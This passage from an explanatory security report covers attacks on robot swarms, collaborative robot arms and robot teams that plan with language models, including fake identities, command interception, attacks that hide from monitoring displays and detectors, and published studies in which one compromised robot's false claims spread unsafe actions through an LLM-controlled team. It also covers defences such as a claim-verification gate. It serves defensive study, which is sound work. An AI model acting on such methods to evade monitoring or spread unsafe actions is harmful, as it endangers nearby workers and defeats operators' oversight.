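Robots can shorten the wait by combining their assessments. After the provisional stage, each robot sends its neighbours a list of the robots it trusts. Drone 4 then makes its final decision about drone 9 by majority vote among the neighbours it provisionally trusts and that can also hear drone 9.

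Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues calculated how much pooling opinions helps in networks where every robot hears every other. They assumed ten malicious identities that the radio test could detect for each honest robot, and one malicious robot that it could not detect for every two honest robots. With ten honest robots, pooling cut the number of rounds needed from 22 to 10. With a thousand, it cut the number from 43 to 6, because each robot had many more opinions to draw on. These numbers of rounds give an even chance of getting all the decisions right, so a cautious designer would allow more.

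Pooling can work with a malicious majority of this size because most of the false identities lose their votes at the provisional stage. But the signals must contain some usable evidence, or an honest minority could only guess which group to believe. The honest robots must also remain connected to one another after they drop the malicious ones.

The remaining condition concerns malicious robots that use only one name. They pass the radio test, so they keep their votes. Whenever drone 4 judges drone 9, the honest robots that can hear both drones must outnumber the malicious single-name robots that can. Drones 4 and 9 are included in these totals. An attacker with enough real robots in one part of the swarm can break this condition there, even if most robots in the whole swarm are honest.

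The calculation also assumes that errors are independent from one round to the next, which is doubtful for radio signals. If two honest drones fly close together for a minute, their signals may look alike in every round. Adding up the scores would then make their neighbours more confident in the same mistake.

False robots can also make a network look safer than it is. In one example from the paper, a network of twelve real robots and two false ones appears to have enough links for W-MSR, the filter that discards extreme values, to withstand one malicious robot. Without the two false robots, the network has too few links to withstand any. Vetting the members first lets the robots calculate how many malicious robots their network can tolerate.

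### A flock that has to decide quickly

Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues tested crowd vetting in a simulated flock of 13 robots following a target. The target moved at 2 metres a second, and the robots could reach 4.5. Ten seconds in, an attacker took over three of the robots, and each of the three invented another robot next to the nearest honest one. Without vetting, the honest robots moved to avoid colliding with the false ones, which drew them away from the target. Vetting let them reject the false robots in time to keep following it.

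The attackers in this simulation pushed slowly. The paper also gives a formula for the shortest time in which an attack could drive the flock out of the range from which it is sure to recover. If $u$ is the robots' top speed, $v$ the target's speed and $k$ the strength with which the robots steer towards the target, the time is

$$\Delta = \frac{u - v}{k(u + v)}$$

The simulation used $k = 3$, which gives $2.5 / 19.5$, or about 0.13 seconds. A drone could hardly complete one spin in that time, let alone exchange several rounds of messages. Against a fast attack, the flock would therefore need to vet robots before reacting to them. But ignoring every unvetted newcomer is also dangerous, because some are real and the flock could collide with them. Cameras or distance sensors would help, since an invented robot has no body to detect.

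### Checking movements against a plan

Robots that can see their neighbours can also check whether each one is where it should be. Suppose the carts in a warehouse receive their routes at the start of a shift, and cart 2 is due to pass cart 1 at the end of aisle 5 at 10:04. If cart 1's camera detects no cart there, cart 2 is late or has gone somewhere else, whatever position it reports by radio. This check works even if an attacker has taken over cart 2 and has all its keys.

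A planner can strengthen the check by scheduling such meetings often. If cart 2 meets another cart every two minutes, and the nearest restricted area is a three-minute round trip away, it cannot go there and back without missing a meeting. Frequent meetings make the carts' routes longer, however, and a spilled pallet can make an uncompromised cart miss one. An attacker who controls both carts can have each falsely report that it saw the other.

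### An attacker that takes a robot's place

If neighbours check that a robot is physically present, an attacker can use a real robot. Li, He and colleagues describe in *Securing Mobile Robotic Networks Against Replacement Attack* how an outside robot could take over a member's place in a formation. Each follower in such a formation keeps a set distance and direction from the robots whose messages it uses, so an attacker who controls one robot's reported position can influence the robots that follow it.

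The attacker starts out knowing nothing about the formation. It works out which robots follow which, and how they avoid obstacles, by watching the formation take shape. If the formation has already settled, the attacker can disturb it and watch it recover. The attacker then chooses a victim, for example the robot with the most followers.

Next, the attacker blocks the victim's radio and sends messages under its identity. At the same time, the attacker drives close to the victim, which triggers the victim's obstacle avoidance and makes it move out of position. The other robots' sensors measure distance and direction but cannot identify a robot, so they detect two objects close together. The messages appear to come from the member they know, and one of the objects is at the position given in the messages.

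This attack would also evade many of the radio checks. Only one robot is transmitting under the victim's name, so no second name has a matching profile, and the signal comes from the reported position. A hardware fingerprint like SecureLink's might reveal the change of transmitter, but Li and colleagues use the shape of the formation instead.

A robot in formation has a known place relative to the neighbours whose messages it uses. Li and colleagues describe this relationship with a "convex neighbour polygon". Their defence relies on it while the other robots cannot tell the attacker from the victim. The attacker can respond by using false messages to move the neighbours, so that the polygon no longer helps the defence. Li and colleagues work out when the links between robots allow this, and how to choose the links in advance to make it harder. They tested the defence in simulation, where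 robots keep to their places more reliably than they would in wind or on rough ground.

### A real robot under an attacker's control

If an attacker captures drone 7 and reprograms it, only its behaviour can reveal the attack. The drone's radio, sensors and keys are all genuine, it transmits under one name, and it is where it reports to be.

Wang and colleagues propose testing a drone's behaviour throughout the flight. The swarm's manager mixes small test tasks, such as flying quickly to a given point, with the real work. It measures how long the drone takes and how far from the point it ends up, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the drone is an insider. Suppose the manager starts with a probability of 10 per cent, and honest drones arrive late in a tenth of tests while insiders arrive late in half. One late arrival raises the probability to 36 per cent, and a second raises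 it to 74 per cent.

The manager accepts drones it rates as trustworthy and rejects those it rates as hostile. For uncertain cases, it combines trust scores from several neighbours. Good behaviour raises a score gradually, and its effect fades with time. Bad behaviour brings an extra penalty, meant to deter drones from building up trust and misusing it later.

The approach relies on insiders performing worse in the tests. Wang and colleagues expect them to save energy for a later attack and so arrive late or miss the target. Some may, but an attacker who knows about the tests can do them well. An honest drone may also fail because of an old battery or a headwind. The test tasks use energy that the swarm needs for its mission.

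Wang and colleagues simulated 500 drones, a fifth of them insiders, to test a combined defence against insiders, false satellite signals and attacks that spread through the network. They report that it cost less than the alternatives, but not how many insiders it caught or how many honest drones it rejected. A captured drone that passes every test and lies only once, about the one gully that matters, would give the manager very little evidence against it.

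## Intercepting and changing the commands of cobots

Neighbouring drones may detect false messages from a captured drone, but a cobot usually has only the machines that send it work and the people who watch its screen. An attacker who intercepts the messages between them can change the cobot's task, its movement or the status that reaches the worker, even if every machine in the chain is working properly.

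### From the production server to the arm and back

In the welding cell, job orders go from the production server through a station computer to the robot controller, and status reports go back to the pendant and the operator's screen. The table shows the stages of an order along this path, as well as the settings that engineers load separately.

| Link | What it carries | What an interceptor could change |
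|---|---|---|
| Production server to station computer | Job orders with start times and priorities | Which job runs, and in what order |
| Station computer to robot controller | Program choice, target positions, speeds, payload | Where the arm goes, how fast, and the weight it is set up to carry |
| Engineer's computer to robot controller | Safety settings and tool data | Limits on speed, force and working area |
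| Main computer to axis computer | A stream of motion targets | The path of each joint |
| Robot controller to pendant and screen | Operating mode, motor state, position, alarms | What people believe the arm is doing |

An attacker can change a command with little effort early in its path to the motors. A job order is a single message, and if an attacker alters one digit, the controller plans the new movement itself. Inside the controller's cabinet, the attacker would have to rewrite a continuous stream of messages in time with the motors, and someone standing at an open cabinet has simpler ways to do damage. Quarta and colleagues did find that the parts of their ABB controller accepted one another's messages without checks, and that a screwdriver could open the cabinet's lock.

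If an interceptor changes a cobot's target position from 400 to 600 millimetres from the base, the arm reaches 200 millimetres further, perhaps over the bench where someone is working. Doubling the arm's speed halves the time that person has to step back.

The payload setting is a less obvious target. It tells the controller the weight of the tool and workpiece, which the controller uses to calculate how hard the motors must push. If the setting is 5 kilograms for a part that weighs 1, the motors push upwards too hard. A cobot that detects collisions by comparing expected and measured forces will also use the wrong expected force. Quarta and colleagues warn that false data about the workpiece can make an arm exceed its safe force.

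Engineers seldom change safety settings after installation, so an attacker intercepting commands might wait months for the chance to alter one. A limit altered in transit would stay in the controller until somebody checked it, even after the attacker had left the network.

Altering the displayed status doesn't move the arm, but a worker who reads "motors off" may approach an arm that is about to start. On the ABB arm, the pendant's emergency stop has its own wires to the safety controller, so false network data would not disable it. Quarta and colleagues warn that pendants with wireless or software-based stop buttons give an interceptor more opportunity to interfere.

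### A reordered queue

Suppose the welding cell also has an inspection stand on the far side from the worker. At ten o'clock, two orders with the same start time are ready. Order A (priority 8) is for the arm to carry a finished frame from the welder to the stand, which takes 40 seconds. Order B (priority 5) is for the arm to fetch the next part from the loading station. The order with the higher number goes first, so the screen lists A and then B. The worker uses those 40 seconds to put a new part in the loading station's clamp.

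An interceptor between the production server and the station computer changes job B's priority from 5 to 9, so the station computer runs B first. The arm reaches the loading station at four seconds after ten, while the worker's hands are still in the clamp. If the interceptor also alters the status on its way back, the screen still shows A as the current job.

Both orders are genuine, and the arm follows its usual path at its usual speed. A cobot is allowed to enter a shared area, so its arrival won't necessarily trigger a stop. Its force limits determine how hard it can press on a hand. The production server's record would show a 5 and the station computer's record a 9, but someone would have to compare the two to notice the mismatch.

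The attack works because the cell relies on the schedule to keep the arm and the worker apart. If the program for B waits until the worker presses a button, the changed priority only slows production. The button needs to be wired directly to the controller, because the interceptor could forge a signal sent over the same network.

An interceptor could also change the sequence of a cobot's orders without altering their contents. If the station computer runs each order as soon as it arrives, delaying one order for a few seconds lets the next run first. A signature on each order would not reveal the delay, but a sequence number in each signed order would prevent the swap if the station computer refused to run order 42 before order 41.

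### Interception, open interfaces and takeover

Reports of hacked cobots often confuse three attacks. One is interception, in which an attacker alters messages as they travel between two machines. This can work even if neither machine has a software flaw, because the messages are unprotected.

An attacker can also send new commands to an interface that requires no login. The legitimate sender keeps transmitting, so the robot may receive conflicting commands, and the operator may notice. Signing the production server's messages does not prevent this attack if the controller still accepts unsigned commands through another interface.

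An attacker who takes over the controller runs their own software on it and can alter programs, settings and status reports. The controller might then check every signature correctly and still move the arm somewhere other than commanded. The only remedy is to repair the flaw that let the attacker in and then clean the controller.

One attack can lead to another. An open interface may contain a flaw that allows takeover, and an attacker who has taken over a station computer can alter the messages that pass through it to the robot. The distinction between takeover and message tampering still matters when judging evidence, because an experiment that begins with a compromised controller does not show how easily someone could change its messages from outside.

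### Experiments that changed messages in transit

Few published experiments intercept a cobot's commands in this strict sense. *Attacking Digital Twins of Robotic Systems to Compromise Security and Safety* (Carr, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the clearest one. A digital twin is a software model that runs in step with a real machine, in this case a UR10 cobot made by Universal Robots. When the model's shoulder joint turned, the model sent the new joint angles over the local network and the real arm turned too.

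The researchers intercepted these messages and changed the angle of the shoulder joint. The real arm kept rotating in one direction, whatever the model did. They also attacked a small wheeled robot, and give the example of changing a speed command from 1.0 to 1.5 metres a second. Both systems used the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used robot software with no security measures switched on by default. Carr and colleagues suggest encrypting the messages or moving to its successor, ROS 2. They give no measurements, so the study shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works or how quickly a worker would notice.

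An earlier paper, *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020), tested the industrial version of the same software by placing an attacker between a control station and the rest of the robot network. By replaying old messages to the station, the attacker could hide the system's true state from the operator while sending harmful commands to the equipment.

A replay can give itself away if the operator issues a new command and the old recording shows no response. Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, worked out how to avoid this by altering the commands and the feedback together. In their model, a remote computer sends each joint a speed $u$ and reads back its angle $q$. For a single joint, the attacker replaces these with

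$$\tilde u = s\,u, \qquad \tilde q = \frac{q}{s} + d$$

where $s$ is any number except zero and $d$ is an offset that makes the first reading correct. If the joint starts at angle $q_0$, the offset must be $q_0(1 - 1/s)$.

Suppose a joint starts at 10 degrees, the computer orders a turn of 20 degrees, and $s$ is a quarter. The joint turns only 5 degrees, to 15. The offset is −30, so the altered reading is $4 \times 15 - 30 = 30$ degrees, which is what the computer would receive if the joint had turned the full 20 degrees. With $s = -1$, the joint turns the wrong way, to −10 degrees, and the reading is still 30. The attacker needs to know only the arm's starting position, not where it is supposed to go.

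For a whole arm, the two factors become matrices that must cancel when multiplied. Ueda and Blevins tested this on a six-joint FANUC arm programmed to draw a smiley face. They scaled, mirrored and skewed its movements, while the errors the controlling computer observed stayed close to those of a normal run. When they altered only the commands, a detector estimated the change and corrected for it, leaving an average error of 2.3 millimetres, compared with 1.7 without an attack.

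The arm in this test was an ordinary industrial robot, and the researchers appear to have altered the data within their control software, not on a tapped cable. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the mathematics than for the practicality of a break-in. An attacker on a real line would have to control traffic in both directions. The attack also disguises only the data, so anyone watching the arm would see it draw the wrong face. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) uses this kind of mismatch for detection by comparing the robot's reported movements with camera images.

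Monitoring systems that rely on the robot's own data are vulnerable in practice too. In *CORMAND2*, Pu, He and colleagues (2024) collected more than three million data packets from seven industrial robots and built an attack that went beyond interception. It altered a robot's program and sent the factory's monitoring system false status messages that replayed earlier, normal motion data. On six robots, the attack evaded existing detectors based on motion data.

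*Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) describes the most thorough deception of an operator, tested in an electric company's laboratory with a real operator screen and real industrial controllers. SCADA systems let operators monitor and control equipment from a distance. The attackers swapped "open" and "close" commands while the screen showed the result the operator intended. The attacks caused a blackout and possible equipment damage in the test system. Factories use the same general type of controller between the production server and the robots, so a similar deception is plausible there, though the tests did not include a robot.

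In an earlier example from surgical robotics, *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), researchers connected an extra computer to the network between a surgeon's console and a Raven II robot. They could then read and change the messages while twenty students used the robot to move rubber blocks around a pegboard. A person who steers a robot continuously can feel that something is wrong and stop, but a cobot in automatic mode has no operator steering it who could notice the problem this way.

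Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size and timing. *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023) examined what these might reveal about a Kinova Gen3 cobot. The researchers recorded encrypted traffic while the arm picked up an object, poured water, turned on a switch and pressed a key. An eavesdropper who can tell such actions apart could choose when to block a message without being able to read it. The researchers only listened to the traffic and did not alter the arm's commands.

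None of these experiments changed the order or priority of a cobot's jobs. The closest was the test on the Milan teaching line, where researchers changed a drilling instruction, but they did so in a database. The reordered queue follows from the rules for job orders, but no experiment shows how often a real cell would accept the change or how often a worker would be in the way.

Evidence from real factories is also scarce. In Communications of the ACM, Jon Clay of the security firm Trend Micro describes man-in-the-middle attacks on cobots mainly as a way to gather information for later attacks. Yair Attar of OTORIO, which monitors industrial networks, says that several attacks on cobots have been reported but that the details often stay private. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers changed commands or only copied data.

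### The attacks of 2017

Two pieces of research in 2017 drew wide attention to the security of industrial robots. In both, the researchers gained control of the robot's software, so neither was mainly about interception. Quarta and colleagues first defined five classes of attack based on what the attacker changes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | The settings that keep each joint on its path, or the recorded weight and shape of the tool | Inaccurate, unstable or too forceful movement |
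| Perceived state | What the operator's display shows | A worker approaches a running robot |
| Actual state | The robot's mode or motor state, without the operator's knowledge | The robot starts at full speed beside a worker |
| Production logic | The task program | Hidden defects in the product |
| Calibration | The controller's record of where each joint is | Sudden or erratic movement |

In a test, the researchers entered the ABB controller through flaws in its network services, including login details that ABB had written into the software. Once they had full control, they halved one control setting for the first joint. The arm drifted less than 2 millimetres from a straight line, which can still ruin a workpiece.

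Quarta and colleagues also replaced the pendant's software so that its display showed "manual" and "motors off" while the robot was in automatic mode with its motors on. This was a takeover, but they note that an attacker on the local network could also have altered the software while the pendant downloaded it from the main computer, because the pendant did not check a signature. They prepared harmful calibration files but did not run them, because the files could have made the arm destroy itself. A technician who normally operated the robot examined the files and confirmed the danger.

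Quarta and colleagues also studied the software of ABB's two-armed cobot, YuMi, though they did not have the robot itself. They found the software nearly the same as that of the caged arm they had tested. On YuMi, a worker switches between manual and automatic mode on the pendant's screen instead of turning a physical key. The code suggested that an attacker could make the same switch without the worker noticing, but no one demonstrated this attack on the cobot.

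ABB fixed most of the flaws in new versions of its software. Some flaws were hard to remove because the robot's start-up process depended on them. ABB also said it had deliberately left its password file weakly protected, because the login system was meant more to prevent users' mistakes than to stop attackers.

In *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017), IOActive combined six flaws to change the safety settings of Universal Robots' UR3, UR5 and UR10 over a network. One interface revealed the software version to anyone who queried it. Another accepted commands without a login, and these could read and change parts of the robot's state but not its safety settings.

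IOActive reached the settings by exploiting a memory error in the second interface and taking over the controller. The attack then replaced the file that held the safety limits. Installers often write the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, on the robot so they can spot a change, so IOActive made the new file produce the same checksum. After a restart, the attack could move the arm with altered limits and disabled emergency inputs.

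This sequence began and ended with the use of open interfaces, with a takeover in between. IOActive demonstrated it on the manufacturer's simulator, using the control program from a real robot. The demonstration is good evidence of the software flaws, but it does not show how a physical arm and its separate safety electronics would have responded.

IOActive had told the manufacturers about the flaws in January 2017. By August, Rethink Robotics had fixed those in its cobots, Baxter and Sawyer, but Universal Robots had not fixed its own, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*. In 2018, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues still saw no sign that Universal Robots had acted. They worked for a robot security firm, so they had a commercial reason to emphasise this.

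*Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots* (Chan, Chow and Tang, 2022) describes further weaknesses in the same family of cobots, in the update process of the UR3. The manufacturer encrypted its updates with the same secret key in every version the researchers studied, and anyone could extract the key from the software. The robot checked only whether an update's contents matched a checksum in the same file, not who had made the update. The researchers could therefore create a false update and remove the password that protects the safety settings. They recommended that the manufacturer sign its updates with a private key that never leaves the company.

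By 2026, owners of Universal Robots' cobots could switch off individual network interfaces and restrict which computers could connect. In November, Mattalian (2026) reported in *Universal Robots Embeds New Accessibility Features, Cybersecurity Platforms* that the company was building security features into its seventh-generation robots and its newer software, PolyScope X. But the older PolyScope 5 had needed an urgent fix in May.

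### The PolyScope 5 flaw

The flaw, CVE-2026-8153, was in the Dashboard Server, an interface through which other computers can control a robot remotely. IOActive had used the same interface in 2017 to read the software version. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) explains that the interface passed text from the network to the robot's operating system without properly removing characters with a special meaning there. Anyone who could reach the interface could therefore run commands on the controller without logging in.

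Vera Mens of Team82, the research group of the security firm Claroty, found a flaw in PolyScope 5 that lets an attacker take control through an open interface without intercepting anything. The Dashboard Server must be switched on, and the attacker must be able to reach its network port. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and affects every PolyScope 5 version before 5.25.1, which fixes it.

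CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), published on 14 May, says the agency had received no reports of public exploitation of the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, includes CISA's further assessment that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software. The threat-tracking service OffSeq, using exploit indexes dated 30 October, still listed no evidence of real attacks and noted that the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited ones. It also warned that missing evidence does not prove safety, a sensible caution for robots whose owners may keep few logs.

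Mens explained in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* how one vulnerable cobot could affect a whole factory. Its control box is an ordinary Linux computer, often connected to other equipment. At the least, an attacker gains complete control of one cobot, which may endanger people nearby. The attacker may then be able to reach the rest of the fleet and the machines around it.

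The computers that send jobs to cobots have similar flaws. *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported a flaw affecting 26 products, with fixes for 13. CODESYS is software for programming and running industrial controllers, including the kind often placed between a factory server and a robot. An attacker who took over such a controller could alter job orders before they reached the cobot, even if the cobot had no known flaw.

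### An operator locked out of a walking robot

Besides the missing login and the hidden second session, the Vision 60, which is a legged robot and not a cobot, has a third flaw that lets an attacker intercept its traffic. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, the link between the robot and its operator's app has no cryptographic protection for the integrity or authenticity of messages. An attacker on the local network can get between the two, manipulate the traffic and disconnect the operator, then start a new connection and prevent the operator from regaining control.

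The case is relevant to cobots because the weakness is in the link between operator and robot. A worker with a tablet could lose contact with an arm in the same way if the tablet and the controller did not authenticate each other. However, a worker beside a cobot can usually press a wired emergency stop, while the operator of a walking robot may be out of reach and have only the app. A cobot cell that relied on a wireless tablet for stopping as well as starting would lose much of this advantage.

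INCIBE rates the flaw as high severity and describes what an attacker could do, but reports no attack or injury.

### Separating networks and closing unused interfaces

For owners who could not update PolyScope 5 immediately, Universal Robots recommended three measures to keep attackers from using the robot's interfaces: placing the robot behind a firewall and away from the business network, disabling the Dashboard Server if the application did not need it, and allowing connections only from trusted computers. CISA gives similar firewall advice for industrial equipment in general.

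If a factory's cobots share a network with 300 computers, an attacker can try to contact every cobot once an employee opens a harmful attachment on any of those computers. If the cobots are in a separate zone and the firewall admits only the production server, the attacker must first take over that server or find another way in. These measures are cheap compared with new robots, and they also help when a flaw has no fix yet. Quarta and colleagues point out that factories often delay updates because stopping production is expensive or new software may break something that works.

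Many factories separate their networks less than their owners assume. Mens told SecurityWeek that the networks around cobots are often "flat", so every device can reach every other. In 2017, Quarta and colleagues surveyed 20 robot specialists. Thirty per cent had robots accessible from the internet, and 76 per cent had never commissioned a professional security assessment. The sample is small and old, but the researchers also found 28 robots through public search services that index internet-connected devices.

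Maintenance connections can bypass the firewall. Some manufacturers fit robots with a mobile-data device to monitor and repair them remotely. Quarta and colleagues warn that if the mobile network is badly configured, factories that use robots from the same manufacturer can connect to one another's machines. A virtual private network, which encrypts a remote connection, is safer, but CISA cautions that it is only as secure as the devices connected to it. A technician's infected laptop can give an attacker direct access to the robot zone.

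Customers can close an interface only if nobody needs it, and Mens notes that they use the cobot's network port to collect data, operate other machines and control the arm remotely. They can instead allow only certain addresses to connect, but an address is an identity that a sender can claim, so an attacker already inside the zone may be able to take over a trusted computer's address.

Chan and colleagues found that a person with access to the UR3 cobot's touchscreen could change its system and safety settings even when the USB and network ports were blocked. They recommend locking the screen until the user logs in.

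A firewall is also a poor defence against interception on a route it has to keep open. The power-industry researchers had a commercial firewall between the operator's screen and the controllers, and their false messages still deceived the operator. In the welding cell, the firewall must let job orders through to the station computer. It can check the sender's address and the destination service, but an order with priority 9 looks as legitimate to it as one with priority 5.

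## False messages among robots that plan with language models

A job order has a fixed format, so a station computer can at least identify which digit is the priority. Robots that plan with a language model exchange ordinary sentences instead. One sentence might report an observation, pass on an approval and suggest a new plan, and the receiving robot's model has to infer from the wording how much weight to give each part.

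### How a sentence becomes a movement

Suppose three robots, A, B and C, move pallets in a warehouse, each with its own language model. Each model receives the task, the safety rules and a description of the scene, and ordinary software turns its answer into commands, as in the ground vehicle that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed. In this team, robot B's model also reads messages from A and C, and its answer can include a message to a teammate as well as an action.

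One of B's rules is to stay out of the loading bay while people are working there. If a stranger tells B to drive into the bay, the model can compare the request with the rule and refuse. But if robot A falsely reports that the bay is empty, driving in no longer seems to break the rule. The report changes the facts B plans from without changing its instructions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a planner working from false facts can follow its user's instructions faithfully and still produce the plan an attacker wants. OWASP would class the result as goal hijack.

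A valid signature from robot A would not prove that the bay is empty, because an attacker may control A, or A may be repeating what somebody told it. The filters that protect a swarm's average don't help much either. W-MSR can discard a heading of 90 degrees when the other headings are close to 0, but "empty" and "occupied" are not points on a scale, and A may be the only robot near enough to look.

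### Three ways to plan together

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, compare three arrangements for a team like this. (This is a different group from the one that built SecureLink.)

In the first, the robots exchange messages directly and take turns until each has chosen an action. A's false report goes straight into the text that B's model reads. If B accepts the report, B may repeat it to C, which then receives the same claim from two teammates although it came only from A.

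In the second, another language model acts as a central planner and proposes a plan, which the robots then discuss. A can present its report as an update to that plan. Because B's model receives the report alongside the planner's genuine plan, the report can look more official than it is.

The third arrangement keeps the planner involved throughout. The robots send it feedback instead of talking to one another, and it revises their assignments. A tells the planner that the bay is empty, and the planner sends B there. B receives a genuine order from the planner and may see no sign that it was based on A's claim. But every claim has to pass through the planner, so the designer can put a single check there.

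A single central model could also choose every robot's action without discussion. Huang and colleagues left this design out because its robots cannot pass claims directly to one another.

### How far one false claim travels

The group's earlier study, *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in May and tested only attacks made by talking directly to a robot. The attacker could speak to one robot, called robot 0, in ordinary language, but had no access to the other robots, the models or the software.

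In the three scenarios, robots patrolling a warehouse had to stay in their own zones, robots in a hospital had to respect patients' privacy, and a group escorting hazardous cargo had to keep its formation. The equipment description mentions a connection to physical Unitree robots, but according to the ethics statement, all the experiments took place in simulation.

The study's first measure, obedience, is the share of the attacker's messages accepted by robot 0 that it then carried out. If robot 0 accepts two messages out of ten and carries out both, its obedience is 1.00. The model Kimi K2 scored 1.00 in the escort scenario.

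Infectiousness measures the effect on the other robots. Each robot gets a score between 0 and 1 for the violations it commits, and infectiousness is the average of these scores. A violation counts for more if the claim arrived through several robots than if it came directly from robot 0. The highest result was 0.90, for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the warehouse, which does not mean that 90 per cent of the robots misbehaved.

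The fastest attack was again the one with Kimi K2 in the escort scenario. It took an average of 3.0 rounds to compromise the whole team and had an infectiousness of 0.63. Gemini's runs in the warehouse averaged 12.2 rounds. So no single attack produced all three headline figures for obedience, infectiousness and speed.

Huang and colleagues also measured stealth, as the share of all messages that came from the robots rather than the attacker. If the attacker sends three messages and the robots send each other 13, the score is 0.81, the same as Kimi K2's average in the escort scenario. But a sudden burst of conversation among the robots would raise this score, even though it might well alert an operator.

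Of 832 unsafe events, robot 0 triggered 320 directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 512. In 44 per cent of events, the claim had travelled at least three steps. If an operator switched off robot 0 after the first violation, the claim might therefore still be circulating.

A model that reliably refuses direct malicious requests can still act on a teammate's false report, so a model's refusal record did not predict how well the team would cope. In the warehouse, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 100 out of 100 for resisting direct malicious requests, yet its infectiousness was 0.69. GPT-5.1, the newest model, which the group tested only in the warehouse, also scored 100, but its infectiousness was 0.62 and its obedience was 0.77.

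### Two attacker positions and five tasks

In August the group extended the tests to all three arrangements and two attacker positions. An outside attacker could again talk to only one robot, the "entry robot". An insider controlled one robot and could send messages through that robot's normal channels. Neither attacker could alter the models, the messaging software or the central planner.

The five tasks used simulated Unitree Go2 four-legged robots:

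- six robots patrolling a warehouse
- three robots working in a hospital
- five robots escorting hazardous cargo
- six robots and three small drones patrolling a warehouse together
- eight robots inspecting items and handing them to suitable carriers

Huang and colleagues tested direct talk on the first three tasks and the two planner arrangements on the last two. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3, and ran each test with and without written safety rules in the robots' instructions. The abstract gives four attack rates, all for the outside attacker.

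| Rate | What it counts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 96.7% | Outside claims that the entry robot passed on and at least one teammate accepted, repeated or acted on | Direct talk, no safety rules |
| 100% | Cases, among those in which a teammate had taken up the claim, where follow-up messages led to an unsafe action, a bypassed rule or further spreading | Direct talk, with or without safety rules |
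| 97.8% | Targeted unsafe actions that took place (44 of 45) | Planner proposes first; patrol with drones; GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3, with safety rules |
| 88.3% | Targeted unsafe actions that took place (53 of 60) | Planner revises; item handover; GPT-3.5-Turbo, no safety rules |

The 100 per cent figure includes cases where the claim only spread further, so it is not a rate of unsafe actions. The 88.3 per cent figure is the worst result for that arrangement and task. With safety rules in place, the same model carried out 23 of the 60 unsafe actions, and GPT-4o carried out one.

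"Unsafe action" also covers a wide range of behavior, including crossing the edge of a patrol zone, using a camera where the robot shouldn't, and reporting an item falsely. Some of these actions could endanger people, but none of the rates measures injuries.

### Does a central planner help?

Huang and colleagues conclude that teams are most exposed when robots talk directly to each other. The average score for how far false claims turned into unsafe actions was 0.895 for direct talk and 0.344 for a planner that revises. But direct talk was tested on different tasks from the other two arrangements, and the score gives extra weight to violations that take several steps, so it can exceed 1. It reached 1.5 in the hospital, where a robot had to move and then use its camera. Much of the difference between 0.895 and 0.344 may therefore come from the tasks.

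The two planner arrangements are easier to compare because they were tested on the same tasks with the same models. The published results average about 0.61 when the planner only proposes first and 0.344 when it keeps revising. With safety rules in place, an outside claim gained some acceptance in 45.5 per cent of cases in the first arrangement and 30.4 per cent in the second. Keeping the planner involved seems to make outside claims less likely to succeed.

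Having the planner handle all the feedback helped much less against an insider when the safety rules were missing. Without the rules, the insider achieved 30 of 40 targeted unsafe actions with each of the three models on the patrol with drones.

With GPT-4o, on the same patrol and with a planner that proposed first, the rules cut the insider's successes from 30 out of 40 to none. Yet the outside attacker, who should have had the weaker position, still had 31 successes out of 45 with the rules in place. The outsider's total includes violations by the entry robot, while the insider's excludes the robot under the attacker's control, but this can explain at most five of the 31. The rest may come from the different sequences of messages in the two attacks. The study does not separate these effects, so it would be a mistake to treat the insider tests as a worst case.

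On average, though, insiders did better. With safety rules, they scored 0.618, compared with 0.484 for outsiders, and their attacks reached full extent after about 22 rounds instead of 39.

The handover task was generally harder to attack than the patrols. Before handing over an item, a robot can check a teammate's message by inspecting the item and the receiver's capacity, whereas a robot on patrol may have no information besides the message.

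### Checking a claim before a robot uses it

The group's proposed defence, the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate, extends this kind of comparison to other messages. This program checks each message before the next robot or the planner reads it. It records where the claim came from, looks for supporting evidence, such as the result of a local inspection, and marks the claim as verified, unverified, in need of a local check, or contradicted by the evidence.

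Verified messages pass through unchanged. The others also pass through, but with a warning that they don't prove that a job is finished, an area is clear or somebody has given approval. When A reports that the loading bay is empty, B's model would receive the report with a warning that nobody had confirmed it, and B could then check the bay itself.

Huang and colleagues tested the gate only with Qwen3 and kept the safety rules in place. They used one task per arrangement and ran each setting three times. The table gives the share of attack cases that ended in a violation. The last column shows how many of the gate's decisions marked a message as verified.

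| Arrangement and task | Attacker | Without gate | With gate | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talk, warehouse patrol | Outsider | 93.3% | 44.4% | 28 of 131 |
| Direct talk, warehouse patrol | Insider | 100% | 55.6% | 8 of 97 |
| Planner proposes first, patrol with drones | Outsider | 87.5% | 37.5% | 19 of 135 |
| Planner proposes first, patrol with drones | Insider | 66.7% | 54.2% | 37 of 144 |
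| Planner revises, item handover | Outsider | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0 of 40 |
| Planner revises, item handover | Insider | 38.9% | 16.7% | 0 of 63 |

The average violation rate fell from 70.0 to 36.6 per cent, and the number of unsafe actions fell from 81 to 45. This is a real improvement for a program that only adds warnings, but a model can still act on a claim after reading a warning about it, and more than a third of the attack cases succeeded.

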